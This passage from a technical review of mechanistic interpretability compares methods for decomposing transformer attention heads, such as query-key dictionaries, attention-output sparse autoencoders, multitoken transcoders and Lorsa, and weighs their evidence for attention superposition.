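They were also worried that the live features were active unusually often, since superposition depends on sparse features. With 14 to 20 active at a time, the average live feature is active on roughly 3–14% of tokens. But every dictionary ended with fewer live features than the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so these features do not have to overlap there. They would have to overlap inside a single head that used all of them, because a head has only 64 dimensions.

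One of the most frequently active query features was hard to interpret from the text that activates it. The table helped by showing that one of its strongest partners was a key feature active only on the marker at the beginning of a text. Attending to that marker lets a head do almost nothing, so this query feature may effectively switch off several heads.

Wynroe and Sharkey also tested the method on a behaviour that other researchers had studied. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and some heads in layer 10 attend to the names. For two of these heads, the strongest pair matched a key feature for names with a query feature for prepositions and conjunctions. Another query feature, active on titles that a name should follow, also interacted strongly with the name feature. Among randomly chosen features, they found a pair that matches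 months with numbers that might be the day.

Other pairs had no clear interpretation, and Wynroe and Sharkey warned that the texts that most strongly activate a feature can suggest a meaning it does not have. That risk is greater for a pair because both features must be interpreted. They reported no experiments that removed individual pairs to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

One reader asked how the method compared with autoencoders trained on queries and keys in the usual way. Wynroe said that early trials had needed about 16,000 features to reproduce the attention patterns comparably well, but that nobody had tuned those autoencoders properly. This supports the argument about irrelevant variation, but it is not a matched baseline. Another reader worried that features might mix a token's position with its meaning, since GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream.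 The reader suggested checking how much of each feature's activity position alone could explain, but the post does not include this check.

The table's size is also a problem, because the method has to build the whole table before it can mask anything, and doubling the size of both dictionaries makes the table four times as large. Wynroe and Sharkey did not know how large the dictionaries would have to be for bigger models.

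### What the table shows about several heads

The table has an entry for each head, so it shows which pairs affect one head and which affect several. Wynroe and Sharkey called this "far from sufficient" to settle questions about superposition across heads, but a promising place to start.

The two heads that attend to names show why decomposing where heads attend is insufficient. They share their strongest pair, so they attend for the same reason, but they have opposite effects. Earlier research had classified one as a name mover, which raises the score of the name it attends to, and the other as a copy-suppression head, which lowers it. To find out whether heads that share a pair also share a task, researchers need the OV circuit too. Wynroe expected that circuit to be easier to decompose but thought joining the two decompositions would be hard.

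The name features suggested a possible explanation for why GPT-2 small has several name-moving heads that look redundant. Some query features affected the name-moving head more than others. Wynroe and Sharkey proposed that moving names might be several tasks, with different heads specialising in different contexts. If so, some of the apparent sharing between heads would come from describing the task too broadly.

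### Using features from the residual stream

Later researchers have mostly skipped the special dictionaries. Kamath and colleagues take features from sparse autoencoders that already describe the residual stream, and multiply out the score. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the directions of two features with activations $f_a$ and $f_b$, the pair contributes

$$\frac{f_a f_b\; u_a^\top W_{QK}\, u_b}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

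In Kamath and colleagues' method, the contributions of all feature pairs, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors, add up exactly to the head's score. Wynroe and Sharkey's method only approximates the score, because their transcoders discard whatever does not affect the attention pattern. But their mask gives one short list of feature pairs for the whole dataset, while Kamath and colleagues rank the feature pairs again for each pair of tokens.

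Kamath and colleagues also tested their explanations by intervening on the heads that check whether a banana is yellow. They weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these heads only. The heads that detect a match attended less to "banana", those that detect a mismatch attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". These results are much stronger evidence for the explanations than a list of texts that activate the features.

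Other recent papers build tables like Wynroe and Sharkey's without learning a mask. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates scores between features directly from the weights. It looks for query features that concentrate on a few keys, and for key features that attract attention from many queries. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) first splits each query and key into an average part and a part specific to the token. Combining the average query with the token-specific parts of the keys shows which tokens a head tends to attend to regardless of the destination, which the bias term captures in Wynroe and Sharkey's formula.

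*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing description of outputs. Its rules link a feature at an earlier token and a feature at the current token to a change in the likelihood of an output feature. They are a version of skip trigrams that uses features instead of tokens. Such a rule could distinguish the two name heads, because their outputs differ.

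A sum over pairs explains a single attention score, but the attention pattern depends on how scores compete. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every token, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Wynroe and Sharkey trained on the finished attention pattern, so competition influenced which pairs they kept, but their table does not show which pairs compete.

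Explaining single examples can also miss the general rule. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Feature pairs from individual examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

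### Features with more than one dimension

In Wynroe and Sharkey's table, every feature is a single direction, and one feature can have many partners. Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter arrangement in 2025, which they called QK diagonalization. Separate encoders turn a head's queries and keys into features, and the $n$th query feature interacts only with the $n$th key feature. The score is then

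$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_n f_n(q_i)\, g_n(k_j)$$

With 2,400 features on each side, this allows 2,400 interactions per head instead of 5.76 million, and it needs no mask. However, it duplicates features that have more than one partner. The name feature in GPT-2 small, for example, had at least two query partners and would need a separate copy for each. In some versions, Jermyn and colleagues trained on all the heads in a layer together and learned how much each pair contributed to each head.

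With single-direction features, they could not reproduce the patterns well while keeping the number of active features far below $d_{\text{head}}$. That threshold is sensible because singular value decomposition already rewrites any head exactly as at most $d_{\text{head}}$ pairs of directions. In nearly every version they tried, about 1,000 induction features accounted for almost all of the reconstruction, however many features they allowed. Some of these were quite specific, such as one for surnames and one for syllables that start with C or K. When they trained on several heads together, many of the other features cancelled each other out.

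Both projects found that larger dictionaries did not lead to more useful features. Wynroe and Sharkey thought this might mean that attention uses few features, while Jermyn and colleagues suspected that single directions were the wrong unit and moved on to features with several dimensions. Wynroe and Sharkey reported success with 14 to 20 active features, but this does not show which explanation is right. With that many active features on each side, every two tokens can form 196 to 400 feature pairs, whereas the diagonal version gives each query feature only one partner. The two teams also used different models and measures of error.

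Later evidence is mixed. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports that in the heads it examined in Pythia, a family of small language models, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention to a token, though some other heads needed more. Even where a few directions explain each example, the head may need many directions across all texts.

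Luger and colleagues found a likely case in a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. The head also responds to sentiment classification and dialogue, with entirely different features active each time. Many of these features are nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Their best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, matching relevant content to the place where it is needed. A table of single-direction features would divide this behaviour into many pairs that look unrelated.

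Lee and colleagues allow for several dimensions from the start. To isolate a property, such as the category of an item in a list, they collect queries $q$ together with keys that match on that property, $k^+$, and keys that do not, $k^-$. They then subtract one average product from the other:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,{k^+}^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,{k^-}^\top\big]$$

Suppose queries and keys each have two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the property is the first coordinate. A matching key has the same first coordinate as the query, so the product of their first coordinates averages 1, compared with −1 for other keys. The second coordinate is random, so products involving it average zero in both cases. Subtracting the non-matching averages from the matching ones gives $\Delta C$, a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the position for the two first coordinates. In general, singular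 value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that carry the property, and the number of large singular values is an estimate of how many dimensions it has.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, categories such as fruits and animals took one dimension each. Lee and colleagues also gave the model lists of objects in boxes and asked which box held a given object. The heads used the object's place in the list, which took two or three dimensions, and its identity, which usually took nine or ten. Swapping both components between two boxes' keys moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping random components of the same size had almost no effect.

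The method gives better causal evidence than Wynroe and Sharkey had, and it requires no training. But researchers have to decide which property to look for and write prompts that isolate it. The method could not have found the off switch in GPT-2 small unless someone had already suspected it was there. Lee and colleagues list a version without human supervision as a natural next step.

### Pairs of weight components

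Sharkey has since returned to the problem by decomposing the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, whose authors include Sharkey, split each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction $v$ from the residual stream and writes a vector $u^{(h)}$ to the query or key of every head. Multiplying the query and key pieces gives

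$$W_{QK}^{(h)} = \sum_{c,c'} v_c\, \big(u^{(h)}_c \cdot u^{(h)}_{c'}\big)\, v_{c'}^\top$$

The dot product in the middle has the same form as an entry in Wynroe and Sharkey's table, but the pieces must add up to the model's real weights, apart from a small remainder. It must also be possible to remove any combination of the pieces not needed at a given token without changing the model's output, and training searches for the combinations that change it most. Wynroe and Sharkey only required their features to reproduce the attention pattern, which a mechanism different from the model's might also do.

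Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Layer 1 had 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which gives 720 possible pairs per head. GPT-2 small also had fewer on the query side. The four-layer model encodes relative position by rotating queries and keys, so the researchers could plot each pair's strength against the distance between tokens. This separates position from meaning, which Wynroe and Sharkey's table does not do.

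One pair was active on almost every token and had its strongest effect at short distances in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Another pair connected verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", mostly in a single head. This pair sometimes connected a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

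The first pair is good evidence that several heads carry out one attention behaviour together, because removing one piece of the weights affects all of them. It does not show that the layer has more tasks than heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found weak signs that the heads read different information from the recent tokens. If so, the layer may use several heads because one could not carry all of that information.

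## Dictionaries for what heads write: output autoencoders and attention transcoders

Once the attention patterns are fixed, a layer's output is a sum over heads and source tokens, so what heads write is easier to decompose than where they attend.

Kissane et al. joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and trained an SAE on it. In GPT-2 small this vector has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and most of the dictionaries had 24,576 features. A separate SAE for each head could never find a feature that several heads write together, but a feature of the joined vector can span the whole layer. Kissane et al. took the outputs before the matrix $W_O$ mixes them, so the direction $d_i$ of each feature splits into one slice per head. The length of a slice gives a rough measure of how strongly that head writes the feature, and head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

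$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}$$

For example, in a layer of three heads with two numbers each, a feature with the direction (0.8, 0 | 0, 0.6 | 0, 0) has slices of length 0.8, 0.6 and 0. These add up to 1.4, so the heads' shares are 57%, 43% and 0%.

These shares come from the dictionary's weights and are the same for every text. To find out which heads activated a feature in a particular text, Kissane et al. used *direct feature attribution*. Leaving aside the bias and the ReLU, a feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder weights $w_i$ with the joined vector, so it is also a sum over heads:

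$$w_i \cdot z = \sum_k w_{i,k} \cdot z_k$$

Suppose the encoder weights in the example equal the feature's direction. If the three heads output (5, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) in one text, they contribute 4, 0 and 0. If they output (0, 3), (1, 5) and (1, 1) in another, they contribute 0, 3 and 0. The first two heads both have large shares, but only one of them activates the feature in each text. So a feature with evenly divided shares is only a candidate for distributed computation. Each head's contribution can be divided further by source token to show which earlier words activated the feature.

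In GPT-2 small, L0 ranged from 3 in layer 0 to 21 in layer 9. Replacing one layer's output with its reconstruction recovered between 76% (layer 8) and 99% (layer 0) of the performance lost when that output was set to zero. Kissane et al. inspected 30 live features per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable on average.

They also tested the dictionaries on the "Mary and John" sentences. The reconstructions for layers 1 to 6 preserved the model's preference for the right name, but those for layer 0 and the last five layers had noticeable errors. The last five layers contain the heads that move names, including the two that Wynroe and Sharkey examined.

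Earlier researchers knew that some heads in the middle layers pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal contained. Dictionary features in layer 5 suggested that it records whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and". Kissane et al. checked this without SAEs, by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. When they changed the names and added filler text but kept the order around "and", 93% of the model's preference for the right name remained. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. Wynroe had independently made related observations, and Kissane et al. thank Wynroe for discussion.

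### A survey of 144 heads

Kissane et al. used the head shares to survey every head in GPT-2 small. For each head, they inspected the ten features in which it had the largest share. In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features were closely related, so these heads might have only one role. Another 8 had one or two exceptions, and 4 seemed to have exactly two roles. They classed the remaining 82% as polysemantic.

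Kissane et al. confirmed that one head was polysemantic without relying on the dictionary. Switching off head 2 in layer 10 did more damage than switching off any other head in that layer, both when the model had to copy a digit and when it had to complete a web address. Whether some other heads count as polysemantic depends on how broadly one describes a task. All ten features of head 10 in layer 5 tracked the subject of a text, and the annotator called the head polysemantic because the subjects were unrelated. Kissane et al. accept that it could also be a general "context" head with one role.

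The survey also helped explain why layer 5 has two induction heads. Judging by its features, head 1 seemed to need at least two matching tokens before it copies what came next, whereas head 5 usually needs one. Kissane et al. edited real examples with longer matches so that only one token matched. Head 1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5's was still 0.43. This is good evidence that the two heads are less redundant than they look, and it fits Wynroe and Sharkey's suggestion that the name-moving heads specialise in different contexts.

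But the survey provides little evidence about superposition across heads. It selects the features in which one head has the largest share, which favours features that rely on a single head, and Kissane et al. say that it misses behaviour that depends on several. They also leave the QK circuits unexplained, apart from a small study of how some of these features affect one name-moving head.

### A feature that several heads write

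The best-studied feature written by several heads comes from a two-layer model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues first described it in *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (2024). It is active inside questions that begin with "Which" and raises the score of the question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variation in its activation. By contrast, one induction head accounts for 94% of the variation in a feature that predicts a repeated "board".

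The three main heads all copy information from "Which", but in a text where the word occurs twice, one head attended mostly to the more recent occurrence and another attended about equally to both. The heads might be doing one job together, or the feature might be the sum of several slightly different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* therefore leaves open whether the feature is in superposition, and it calls the notion "somewhat confusing and poorly defined".

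The post also suggests that a model might spread one job across several polysemantic heads because this protects the job from interference. Any one of the heads might be disrupted when another of its roles misfires, but they are unlikely to all be disrupted at once. This differs from the usual account of superposition, in which overlap lets a model fit in more tasks but causes interference.

### Overlapping outputs

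If several heads write the same features, their outputs should overlap. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention layers concentrate their outputs in about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across several model families.

The 60% refers to *effective rank*, which measures how evenly activations spread over their main directions. Singular value decomposition gives each direction a size $\sigma_k$. Dividing by the total gives shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is

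$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Two directions with equal shares have an effective rank of 2. If their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 1.38. An output can therefore have an effective rank of 60% while still using every dimension. But the weaker directions contribute little to the model's performance. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 39% of directions were enough to recover over 99% of the performance lost by removing the attention output. For the MLP output, the same recovery took the top 95% of directions.

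That layer has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each, exactly enough to fill the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, so any overlap between heads leaves some dimensions unused. The 2026 conference abstract of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the low rank to such overlap. Outputs could also be uneven because heads write strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Even if overlap is the whole cause, it doesn't show that the layer is short of heads, because heads that share a task would overlap anyway.

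Wang and colleagues think the low rank is why so many dictionary features die. Training usually starts from random feature directions, many of which point largely into dimensions that the layer barely uses. When they started the features inside the most-used dimensions and changed the optimiser, the proportion of dead features in a dictionary of one million fell from 87% to below 1%. They describe the link between low rank and dead features as a strong correlation whose mechanism is unresolved. The number of live features rose from about 130,000 to nearly a million with no change to the model, so it is not an estimate of how many tasks the layer performs.

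### Anthropic's attention transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues wanted to learn which heads carry each feature as part of the dictionary itself. Their first attempt, the *attention replacement layer*, resembled gated attention blocks: they trained a layer with many more heads to imitate the original, and hoped that each head would do one job. To encourage this, they designed a penalty for each head,

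$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Let $\beta$ be 0.75 and let every singular value be 1 or 0. A head that implements two unrelated skip trigrams has a norm of 2 for each circuit and a penalty of $4^{0.75} \approx 2.83$. Two heads with one rule each have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty separates the rules. Now consider one rule that matches on two dimensions and copies two. A single head again has a penalty of 2.83. If two heads divide the copying, each still needs the full matching circuit, and the total rises to $2 \times 2^{0.75} \approx 3.36$. The penalty therefore keeps this rule together.

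Some heads in the replacement layer did implement recognisable skip trigrams or induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and Jermyn and colleagues could not get the training to work well. They turned to simpler experiments, of which the most successful was the *multitoken transcoder*. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder computes the activation $a_n(x_j)$ of each feature $n$ at every source token, as in an SAE.
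2. Each feature has a learned list of weights $m_{n,h}$, one for each original head. These weights mix the heads' existing attention patterns into a pattern for the feature, which moves its activations to the destination tokens.
3. A decoder multiplies what arrives by the feature's output direction $d_n$ and adds up the results.

Together, these steps give the predicted output at token $i$:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_n d_n \sum_j \Big(\sum_h m_{n,h}\, A^{(h)}_{ij}\Big)\, a_n(x_j)$$

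The mixing weights can be negative. Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its attention on the current token and 0.4 on the previous one, and another puts 0.2 and 0.8 on the same tokens. With weights of 1 and −1, the feature's pattern is 0.4 on the current token and −0.4 on the previous one, so it responds to the difference between them. Jermyn and colleagues found many features of this kind but do not know what they are for.

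Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several features often had nearly identical mixing weights. They also found tentative signs that features work better when training jointly learns what information to move and where to move it. Wynroe had expected learning both together to be hard, and the multitoken transcoder only partly does it because it uses the model's original attention patterns unchanged.

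To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The team called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

The result is good evidence that many features need more than one head, but much weaker evidence that the layer has too few heads for its tasks. If every task in a layer used three heads with somewhat different attention patterns, and no head had a second task, the unrestricted transcoder could describe each task with one feature, while the single-head version would need three. Its L0 would be three times as high even though nothing was in superposition. The unrestricted version can also subtract one head's pattern from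 another's to build patterns that no head has, which could improve the fit for any layer. Running the same comparison on models with a known number of tasks, some with spare heads and some without, would show how much of the gap comes from a shortage of heads.

A similar problem affects their evidence for sharing across layers. They trained one SAE on the joined values of layers 4 and 10 and compared it with a separate SAE for each layer. At equal error, the joint SAE had about half the combined L0 of the separate ones. But the residual stream carries much of the same information through both layers. If a token's values record that it is a surname in both layers, two SAEs need two active features and a joint one needs only one, so complete duplication would halve L0. The values are also computed before the attention patterns are applied, so this experiment shows that the layers have similar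 information available to copy, but not that their heads perform a task together.

### Lorsa

Multitoken transcoders borrow their attention patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a replacement layer that computes its own. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, consists of thousands of small heads, here called units to distinguish them from the originals. Each unit $u$ reads one number from every source token, averages these numbers with its attention pattern, and writes the result in one direction:

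$$z^{(u)}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^{(u)}_{ij}\, \big(w^{(u)}_V \cdot x_j\big), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^{(u)}_i\, w^{(u)}_O$$

At each token, only the $K$ units with the largest $z$ contribute. Training minimises the difference between the outputs of the new layer and the original.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units | Separate attention patterns | Units active per token |
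|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

The third and fourth columns differ because units share query and key weights in groups of 64 or 128. Giving every unit its own full-sized QK circuit would take far too many parameters, and He and colleagues found that making the circuits smaller than those of an original head made the fit much worse. So a Lorsa layer has 500 to 1,000 times as many units as the original layer has heads, but only eight times as many attention patterns. He and colleagues note that this sharing raises doubts about whether each unit can be understood independently.

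The extra patterns also seem to help less than one might expect. Lorsa failed to explain 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output when He and colleagues fixed the query and key weights to those of the original heads, and 11.3% when it learned these weights from scratch. The fixed version resembles Anthropic's single-head test, since each unit must use the pattern of one original head, but the results are hard to compare because He and colleagues measured error at a fixed sparsity, while Anthropic measured sparsity at a fixed error.

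Lorsa's units were about as interpretable as SAE features. GPT-4o described units and features in Pythia-160M from examples, then used the descriptions to predict their behaviour on other text. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Some units in Llama-3.1-8B perform small pieces of arithmetic. Given "36+62=", three units fetch the first number: one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

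He and colleagues say that about 25% of their units are spread across several original heads, but the results in their appendix match that figure only if "several" means at least three. They wrote each unit's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs, averaged over more than a million tokens, and counted how many heads it took to account for more than 90% of it. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more, so about half are spread over more than one head. These counts depend on the 90% threshold. For example, a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 10% from another counts as spread over two.

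One of the spread units predicts a repeated "you" and comes almost equally from two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. Both are induction heads, so they may be doing the same job. As with the "Which" feature, the computation is distributed, but there is no evidence that the model lacked a head that could do it alone.

He and colleagues also misreport one piece of earlier evidence for attention superposition. The survey of GPT-2 small interpreted the model's heads and concluded that about 90% had more than one role, but they cite it as having failed to interpret more than 90% of them. The survey's finding is evidence that heads are polysemantic, which is a weaker claim than superposition.

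The 2026 version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds a new type of unit, the "subtoken induction head", which works on characters. Many Lorsa units had previously been dead, as in attention-output SAEs. Wang and colleagues greatly reduced the number of dead units by initializing each group of units from an original head's query and key weights and from the dimensions the head actually uses.

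### Replacing attention and MLPs together

Researchers often trace computations by replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders while holding the attention patterns fixed. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, points out, this leaves the attention patterns unexplained. Researchers can use Lorsa to replace the attention layers too. He et al. first combined it with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered an induction circuit.

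*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied the combination to Leela Chess Zero, which treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa units 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. The players rated the Lorsa units without seeing which squares the units read from, so the 3.73 may understate how interpretable those units are.

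Chess also allows stricter tests, because a program can check whether a description fits the board. One unit in layer 8 appeared to mark the squares that the player's own bishop could reach. This description was correct in 98.7% of the sampled cases where the unit was active, and the unit was active on 85.8% of such squares. A unit in layer 7 had the same description but fitted it less well, with scores of 86.3% and 65.8%. Lin and colleagues use the term "cross-layer superposition" for the way information about a bishop's control passes through the attention layers. In this report's terms, that is distributed computation unless the layers also have more tasks than they can keep separate.

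The same approach now works on a language model. OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, calls the combination a Complete Replacement Model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace computations through one for Qwen3-1.7B.

A Lorsa unit's attention still comes from dense query and key weights, so finding out why it attended to a token takes another step. To do this, He and colleagues remove SAE features from the queries or keys one at a time and measure how much the unit's attention pattern changes. For the "you" unit, the important query features identified the current word, such as "thank", and the important key features identified a "you" and the word before it.
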